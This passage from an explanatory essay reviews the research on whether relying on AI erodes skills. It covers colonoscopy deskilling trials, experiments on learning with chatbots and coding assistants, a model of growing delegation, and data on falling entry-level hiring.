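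The mix of patients also changed. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but it was slightly younger, and patients under 60 are much less likely to have them. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was at least 60. But this adjustment treats a patient of 61 the same as one of 85, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. She adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

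The examinations with AI also raise doubts about how much of the fall in detection was due to deskilling. After the tool arrived, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the endoscopists had kept their skill and the tool had added its usual benefit, the rate should have been about 36 per cent. They may have become less careful even with the tool on, or the tool may have helped less than usual. But fewer of the winter patients may have had adenomas, in which case deskilling would explain less of the fall.

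Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, said his own detection rate could vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small sample, according to The Hospitalist. This is a good reason to ignore the results for individual endoscopists, who each performed an average of only about 42 of the study's examinations before AI was introduced and 34 afterwards. It is a weaker objection to the combined result, because the confidence interval already allows for chance variation between patients.

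### Lost ability or changed habits?

Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. Osmani questions whether people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable version of this idea, called *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably looks for growths, endoscopists may spend less effort scanning each image and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth.

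Endoscopists may have moved their attention to something more useful, but this is still a guess. If they had, we would expect some other result to improve. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 6 per 100 examinations. But the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half in that number, and it did not measure how well the endoscopists exposed the bowel.

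In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists start looking for the AI's marks instead of growths. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. The experiment doesn't show whether they keep looking that way without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov also raise sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, which the Polish detection rate left out. In the reply printed with the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors agree that the loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

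The reply calls the study "hypothesis-generating" and recommends trials with closer attention to control conditions and changes over time. For example, researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to work without AI for several months while others use it, then swap the groups.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that deskilling could have distorted earlier trials of AI. If endoscopists in those trials had become worse at working without AI, comparing results with and without it would exaggerate its benefit. Zhou points out that it is hard to establish whether this happened without checking if the endoscopists who worked without AI in each trial had used it before.

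This matters for a hospital that expects to use AI for only some examinations. Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, both compared with endoscopists who have never used it. The hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the tool was off for no more than 57 per cent of examinations. But if 6 of the 8.1 points came from worse unaided work in the trials, the true benefit would be only 2.1 points, and the hospital would be worse off once the tool was off for more than 26 per cent of examinations.

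### Two studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more, because this measure needs no laboratory analysis. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

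| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Their rate also looks higher after AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, there was no clear change. The experienced endoscopists' rate after AI was close to their rate before it. Three of the six did better and three did worse.

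The trial was designed to have a good chance of detecting a change of 5 points. By a rough calculation from the number of examinations, it had about a four in five chance of detecting a fall of 5.5 points among the experienced endoscopists, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall of 3 points. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but weak evidence against a small one. It also would not have detected a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas.

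The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have had little opportunity to lose skill, since an endoscopist who ignores the AI and keeps searching as before is still practising. AI did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some found its sound signal disturbing.

The two studies also measured unaided work at different times. Endoscopists in Poland were switching between days with and without AI, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is removed. That would explain why the results differ, but so would a fall in Poland caused by patients or workload.

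Longer-term evidence comes from a single hospital centre in Japan, which Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied from 2021 to 2023 in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. AI was installed in half of the examination rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the results for 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients continued to improve in examinations without AI, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

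An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, which seems too strong. Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may improve with experience over three years, with or without AI. AI could have slowed their improvement without causing any visible decline, and only a comparison group that never used it could show this. The editorial notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also describes the decline in the Polish study as strongest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced.

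*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different concern. Endoscopists found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and their detection rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high without it. The letter suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually much easier to see than small adenomas, so a difference between the patients seems more likely than AI causing experienced doctors to miss half the cancers. If so, matching the patients did not make the groups fully comparable, which is also a reason to be cautious about the reassuring results.

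| Study | Unaided work took place | Loss it could have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days when AI was off | About 6.5 points, but not its cause |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After AI was removed | About 5.5 points among experienced endoscopists, for polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI, over three years | A large and lasting decline, but not slower improvement |

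The figures for the first two studies are rough estimates of the smallest fall that each had a four in five chance of detecting. The Polish study could easily have missed a true fall of 3 points, because a measured fall had to reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If AI does reduce detection, the true effect may well be smaller than 6 points, because a small effect reaches significance in a study of this size only when chance exaggerates it.

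Reviewers treat the question as unsettled. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describe the colonoscopy studies of deskilling as inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of how clinicians perform unaided after using AI. The Norwegian and Japanese studies also measured this, but the review's search results still suggest that little evidence exists in radiology and the rest of medicine.

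### Accounting, navigation and software

In a 2018 study, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used an automated system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Nobody had tested them before they began using the system, so the study is better evidence that such losses occur than of how large they are.

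In a 2020 study, Dahmani and Bohbot measured how well 50 drivers could find their way without GPS in a virtual environment, then retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Retesting the same people comes closer to showing deskilling than a single test would, but 13 people is a very small sample. The researchers also did not decide who used GPS, so something else about the heavy users may explain their decline.

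Although software is often mentioned alongside these cases, the trial of 52 software engineers that Scientific American describes belongs with the evidence on beginners. It tested whether the engineers learned from a new task, not whether they lost an ability they already had.

### Worry about skill loss

Health workers in surveys are far more worried about losing skills than the measurements so far justify. Scientific American reports that 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians in a US survey published in June 2026 worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These answers don't show that the respondents have lost any skill, and news reports of the Polish study may have worried some of them.

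AI may also speed up skill decay without users noticing, a possibility that Macnamara and colleagues raised in a 2024 paper cited by Budzyń and colleagues. If so, a survey of perceived loss would underestimate the problem. But people don't always lose a skill they rarely practise. In Casner's experiment, even pilots who rarely practised hand-flying could still do it well. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors have lost skills should therefore measure their results with AI off instead of asking them.

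### Do lost skills come back?

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables, waiting until he had forgotten much of them, and timing how long he took to learn them again. An experienced caseworker who has forgotten how to assess business accounts will probably need less training than a new colleague. But memorising syllables is very different from deciding claims, so the office cannot use the experiment to estimate how much less.

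There is hardly any direct evidence that people recover skills they lost by using AI. The Norwegian trial is consistent with recovery, but the researchers did not measure a loss and then show that it was reversed. They also combined all the examinations from the last phase, so they could have missed a brief dip in the first weeks after AI was removed. Researchers could test recovery better by measuring whether people's unaided performance falls during a period of AI use, then removing the tool and tracking their results each week.

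How quickly a skill returns matters less when there is time to practise. If its software fails, the benefits office can let caseworkers work slowly for a few weeks while they relearn the rules. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects over the ocean has to fly with the skill he has at that moment.

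## Do beginners still learn when AI does the work?

Someone who has lost a skill can at least try to recover it, but a trainee caseworker who has used the AI system since her first day may never have learned the skill. Her manager could easily miss this, because with the system's help her decisions may be right from the start.

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does a task at the time, from *learning*, a lasting change in what they can do. A trainee can perform very well during practice and learn almost nothing.

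### Why practice scores are a poor guide

Suppose the trainee has to work out a self-employed hairdresser's income. Without the system, she tries to remember which expenses count, works through the accounts, and gets the rent for the salon chair wrong, and her supervisor explains why. Recalling the rules makes them easier to recall next time, working through the accounts helps her see how they fit together, and she learns from the mistake what she had misunderstood. If the system gives her the figure, her work that day will look better, but she can skip all of this practice.

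In a 2006 experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81 per cent of the ideas, against 75 per cent) but less after a week (42 per cent, against 56 per cent). A teacher who tested the students only after five minutes would therefore have picked the method that led to less recall a week later.

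Some difficult work doesn't help beginners learn. A trainee who spends an hour deciphering a bad scan learns nothing about benefits law, and an AI system that reads it for her may leave her more time to learn. Delegation becomes a problem when the system does the work she was supposed to learn.

### When the AI gives the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It covered nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher explained a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes.

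During practice, the control group had only textbooks and notes. Another group used GPT-4 through an open chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used a guided tutor, which had the correct solutions and followed teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with the control group | Unaided exam score, compared with the control group |
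|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a fairly modest learning loss of 0.19 standard deviations in the open-chatbot group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in that group outscored about 42 percent of control students. Students who used the guided tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

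The students did not notice the difference. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that those with the open chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with the guided tutor thought they had learned more.

Dolan also reports that most students with the open chatbot just asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. The students may therefore have done badly because they hadn't practised, or because they had copied faulty methods. The trial can't separate these explanations, since the guided tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so if faulty answers caused the harm, better models should have removed most of it.

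Later experiments suggest that correct answers can do harm too. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online and analysed the results of 1,058. Some could consult GPT-5, which had the correct solutions, while they worked on fractions or reading questions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem.

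| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying. As a result, they excluded 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment they tested everyone before the practice began, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

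The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. In the second fractions experiment, which was by far the largest, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also asked the people given AI in that experiment how they had used it. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Those who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 per cent. They had practised without AI, just like the control group, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their result doesn't show that hints are harmless.

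All of these participants were adults, most of whom presumably learned fractions years ago. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people do just after losing help than of how beginners learn a skill. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so some participants may have stopped trying once they lost the help. They might have recovered by the next day, but nobody tested them then.

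A widely reported study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many of them struggled to quote from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. A more basic problem is that any tool that makes a task easier might reduce brain activity during it, so a reduction doesn't show that someone has learned less.

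### Errors as a source of skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to learning at work. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant capable of writing both programs in full. All the developers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

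The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper describes this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. This is a percentage of the available points, so it isn't comparable with the 17 per cent in Turkey, which is a percentage of the control group's score. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But all of them finished both programs, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

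The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical developer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several jobs at once, which the quiz also tested. The gap between the groups was also widest on the debugging questions. Fixing their own mistakes probably taught the developers without AI how the library works, although Shen and Tamkin did not vary the number of errors to test this.

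The results varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Four developers had it write all the code; they took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. Another four, who kept asking the AI to find and fix their problems, took 31 minutes and averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more interested in Trio.

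The study has other limits. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz came straight after the task. The developers were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn. More than half had at least seven years' experience, so they were new to Trio but not to programming.

Anthropic employs Tamkin, and Shen did the work during one of its fellowships. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the main result runs against its commercial interest. The conclusion that suits Anthropic better, that people can use AI and still learn if they stay engaged, is based on tiny groups of participants.

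### Months instead of minutes

Longer studies are harder to interpret, but they also suggest that students who use AI can learn less. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* describes research by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who tracked about 27,000 pupils in China. Around 80 per cent used AI. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But in exams, they scored 20 per cent below pupils who didn't use AI.

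Good homework predicted good exam results until pupils began using AI, after which those with the highest homework scores tended to do worse in exams. Teachers could therefore no longer tell from homework who was learning. The drop in exam results was concentrated among pupils who rushed their homework. It was small for those who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users.

Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, and the ones who rushed may already have been losing interest in school. The same problem affects the international PISA survey of 15-year-olds. Singh (2026), in *AI helps students with work, but more use doesn't mean better scores*, reports that students who didn't use AI for schoolwork generally did better in science, but struggling students may be more likely to use a chatbot. Students who used AI every week specifically to help them learn did about as well as non-users.

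*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial that randomised access to an AI tutor at a large US university, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the fall was 0.29, but the evidence for an effect was weak. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. If grades partly rewarded that participation, the students may have lost marks without knowing less.

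### When people do learn from AI

The strongest workplace evidence is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a large software company. An AI system suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. With its help they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30 per cent more. Workers with two months' experience and AI did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no AI.

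Those figures measure performance, but the researchers could also look for learning because the system sometimes broke down. When the AI was working, chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter than before workers had it, and during major outages they were 15 to 25 per cent shorter. Workers who had an outage one month after getting the system were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had one after three months were clearly faster. If they had merely come to depend on the AI, they should have slowed down when it failed.

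Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and that customers may have raised different problems during outages. They also measured how long each chat lasted, because they could not tell whether an individual chat had solved the problem. A worker can shorten a chat by solving the problem sooner or by giving up sooner.

The workers who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely had become faster even when an outage left them without it, while those who had often ignored it showed no improvement during outages. This looks like the opposite of what happened in Turkey, where students copied answers and learned less.

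The difference may lie in the task. A suggested reply is an example of good work, and a support worker who sends it soon sees how the customer responds. She can then reuse the wording with the next customer who has that problem. A student who copies the answer to an equation can't use that number to solve the next one. The support workers also kept practising alone, because the system normally made no suggestion in 30 to 40 per cent of chats.

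In some trials, AI tutors have also raised students' scores on tests taken without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from an AI tutor than from classes built around active participation. The tutor had structured lessons and instructions on how to teach, so the result does not carry over to an ordinary chatbot. The researchers measured only immediate gains.

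In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those given no help improved by 1.85 per cent. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and help written by human tutors was not statistically significant.

Even unrestricted access to AI sometimes helps. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which it raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access produced a gain of 0.13 that could have been chance. The students earned money for correct exam answers, which gave them a reason to use the AI to learn. Hindustan Times reports another study, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, in which undergraduates who explored an unfamiliar topic with a chatbot scored higher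 on tests, and still did a week later.

### What separates the results

| Study | Help from the AI | Time of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Answers, often wrong | Same session | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Hints | Same session | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions and reading | Correct answers on request | Immediately | Worse |
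| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | Immediately | Worse |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies to real customers | Outages over several months | Faster |
| Contractor and Reyes | A chatbot for exploring a new topic | Immediately and a week later | Better |

No single feature explains all the results in the table. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which examined AI study materials at a university, concludes that research has not yet identified which feature determines whether a tool helps or harms. A few features do seem important.

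One factor is who makes the first attempt. If the trainee works out the hairdresser's income before she sees the system's figure, she has to recall the rules and can then compare the two answers. If she sees the figure first, she has to imagine what she would have done. Manu Kapur's 2014 experiments support this idea. Students who tackled a maths problem before a lesson understood the concepts better than students who had the lesson first, even though many of their attempts failed. The AI trials provide less direct evidence, because people usually chose when to ask for help.

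Whether the system gives hints or answers is a less reliable guide to whether beginners learn. Hints prevented the harm in Turkey but didn't produce extra learning, perhaps because a student can work through a problem one hint at a time without planning the solution. Beginners can also learn a lot from an answer with a good explanation. Someone who has never seen business accounts may learn more from a complete example than from an hour of guessing.

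Learners gain much less from an attempt if they never find out what was wrong with it. In the fractions experiments, everyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but people who copied from the AI gave few wrong answers and so rarely saw their own reasoning corrected. Similarly, if a trainee caseworker submits claims that an AI system wrote, her supervisor ends up correcting the system's mistakes instead of hers.

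The timing of the test could change the results in either direction. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the benefit of effort appeared only after a delay, so immediate tests may underestimate what learners lose by using AI. But if people do badly because they have just lost access to a helpful tool, they may recover by the next day, and immediate tests would overestimate the harm to learning. A second test a week or a month later would distinguish these possibilities with little extra work.

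*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences by type of task, length of use or version of the model. This is a reason to be cautious about any simple explanation, but it doesn't rule one out, because students in two studies can write essays with the same model but receive finished drafts in one and comments on their own drafts in the other.

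### Competence after years of training

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in education, up from 20 in its March edition, but warned against generalising from them to all US schools. Most of the trials described here lasted between ten minutes and one semester, while becoming a competent caseworker, surgeon or engineer takes years.

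No study has followed people through several years of professional training with AI and compared their unaided competence with that of people who trained without it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial came closer than most, but even its less experienced endoscopists had performed at least 100 examinations, so it could not show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the first day.

No one has measured whether people who trained with AI can supervise it. An office might not mind if its trainees calculate income slowly by hand, as long as they notice when the AI has left out a payslip. Perhaps people can learn to spot such errors by reviewing the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin's quiz gives some reason to doubt this, because the developers who used AI trailed the others most on finding faults in code. But they had spent at most 35 minutes with the library, and a few months of practice at finding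 faults might have closed the gap.

A long trial would be hard to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the task took only about an hour. Few trainees would agree to avoid AI for five years, and few employers would ask them to. The tools would also change several times before the trial ended. Researchers could more easily compare training programmes that adopt AI at different times. For that to work, employers must still be hiring beginners, and somebody must test the trainees without AI before the last programmes adopt it.

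## Can reliance grow until it is hard to reverse?

A trainee who learns little in her first year could still catch up by deciding more claims herself in her second. But the AI system's good results may lead her to delegate more. She then gets less practice and makes more mistakes when she works alone, so the system looks even better by comparison. A whole occupation can grow more reliant on AI in a similar way if employers stop training beginners.

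### A model of one person's reliance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this loop with two equations:

θ̇ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

ṗ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θ is the caseworker's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and p is the share of claims she delegates. A dot over a letter means its rate of change over time.

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which is faster when she decides more claims herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which is faster when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows all change as skill nears 0 or 1, which keeps it between those limits.

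In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how badly she does on her own and (1 − θₐ)² measures how badly the AI does, where θₐ is the AI's skill. The bracket is positive when she does worse than the AI, so she delegates more, and negative when she does better, so she delegates less. κ sets how quickly she responds, and p(1 − p) keeps the share p between 0 and 1.

The paper's main illustration uses θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2. The share delegated, p, stops changing when the caseworker is as good as the system, at θ = 0.5. At that level, learning balances forgetting when (1 − p) × 0.5 = 2 × p × 0.5, so p = 1/3. This tipping point (a saddle, in mathematical terms) lies on a boundary between two regions. If she starts in one, she ends up with full skill and delegates nothing, and if she starts in the other, she ends up with no skill and delegates everything.

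If she starts with a skill of θ = 0.4 and keeps delegating 30 per cent of her claims, learning and forgetting balance when 0.7(1 − θ) = 0.6θ. Her skill therefore settles at about 0.54, slightly above the AI's.

If she bases the share she delegates on her results, she never gets there. The AI is better than she is at the start, so she delegates more. Her skill still rises at first, to about 0.43, but by then she is delegating around 40 per cent of her claims and forgetting as fast as she learns. After that her skill falls and the AI's advantage grows, so she moves towards delegating every claim and having no skill left.

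She would see no warning in her early results. Delegating 30 per cent of claims immediately reduces her average loss (the squared measure in the second equation) from 0.36 to about 0.33, and full delegation reduces it to 0.25. If she worked alone, her loss would start higher but eventually fall to zero. Huang and Vishnoi prove that in their model, anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will at some point do worse than if she had never used it.

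Better AI makes the slide more likely, because the caseworker has to become better than the system before she can see from her results that she should delegate less. Suppose she has a skill of 0.6 and delegates 30 per cent of her claims. If the AI's skill is 0.5, she sees that she does better alone, takes claims back and keeps improving. If the AI's skill is 0.7, she delegates more and loses her skill. This increase in the AI's skill moves the tipping point from a caseworker skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 33 per cent to a caseworker skill of 0.7 and a share of 18 per cent. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect. Beginners are the most vulnerable, because they can start the slide by delegating only a little.

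Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to data, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how much a real caseworker can safely delegate. They do report that the two outcomes persisted when they changed the equations, for example by letting people learn from the AI's answers. But the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experts lose skill, so the size of Δ is very uncertain.

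Some of the model's pessimism also comes from its assumptions. Anyone who practises long enough becomes perfect, and in the main version the AI never improves, so a person who works alone always overtakes it. If the system stays better than the caseworker could become, full delegation gives applicants better decisions. Her low skill then does harm only if somebody still needs her to work without the system or to check it.

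An office that tests how well its caseworkers perform without AI should also record how much they delegate to it. If their unaided scores fall steadily while the delegated share rises, the office would have reason to intervene, even if its results were still improving.

### Why employers may train too few beginners

One caseworker's lost skill matters less if the office can hire another expert. But an office can only hire experts if another office has trained them. The table uses invented figures to show how AI could make training a bad deal for the employer that pays for it.

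| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and supervision during two years of training | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Value of the routine work the trainee does | £50,000 | £30,000 |
| Net cost of training her | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Later benefit to whoever employs her as an expert | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Expected benefit to the employer that trained her, if she has a 50% chance of staying | £20,000 | £20,000 |

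Her routine work loses value because the AI can now do it for £30,000. An employer that trained her could expect to gain £10,000 before AI but can now expect to lose £10,000, although employers as a group would still gain £10,000. Economists call the benefit that goes to other employers an *externality*.

Trainees could solve the problem by accepting lower pay while they learn, as the economist Gary Becker argued about general training in the 1960s. In this example, the trainee would have to give up a little over £10,000 across the two years. Some beginners would accept that for a good career, but others could not then pay their rent, and minimum wage laws limit how far pay can fall.

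This externality could also slow economic growth. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) discusses a 2025 model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks and so interrupt the transfer of *tacit knowledge*. Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and people acquire it through practice and by working with experts.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

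The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs, up from a 15 per cent gap in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs.

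Some details fit the worry about training. The gap has opened mainly because employers hire fewer young people, not because more of them leave or lose their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge have done better.

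Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these patterns do not establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, some of the differences between occupations predate generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

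High interest rates are a rival explanation, because firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5 per cent in spring 2023 to 8.2 per cent in December 2025. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, also disputes that AI is to blame so far, but recommends watching for later effects. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell more. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked.

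Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to teach and supervise from a distance, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, and concluded that it is premature to blame AI. According to the blog post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

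The effect seems modest. According to Fortune (2026), a large difference in remote work between occupations (two standard deviations) is associated with about one new hire in 20 being senior instead of junior. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune that he was not convinced, because the study measured remote work only very indirectly. However, Temple University (2026) describes separate research by the economist Joshua Mask with a similar result. He found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but saw no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

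Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, including with data from Lambert and Schindler. They also found that by November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall did not simply continue an earlier one. The two teams measure different things, since the junior share of new hires can fall while the number of young people in exposed jobs keeps pace with other occupations. Remote work and AI have probably both contributed to the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

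The remedy for declining early-career hiring depends on its cause. If remote work is to blame, employers can organise office days around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests. If AI now does the work that used to cover the cost of employing trainees, bringing them back to the office will not restore that work. Either way, an occupation that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer experts in ten years, which is a problem if it still needs them.

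### Knowledge collapse

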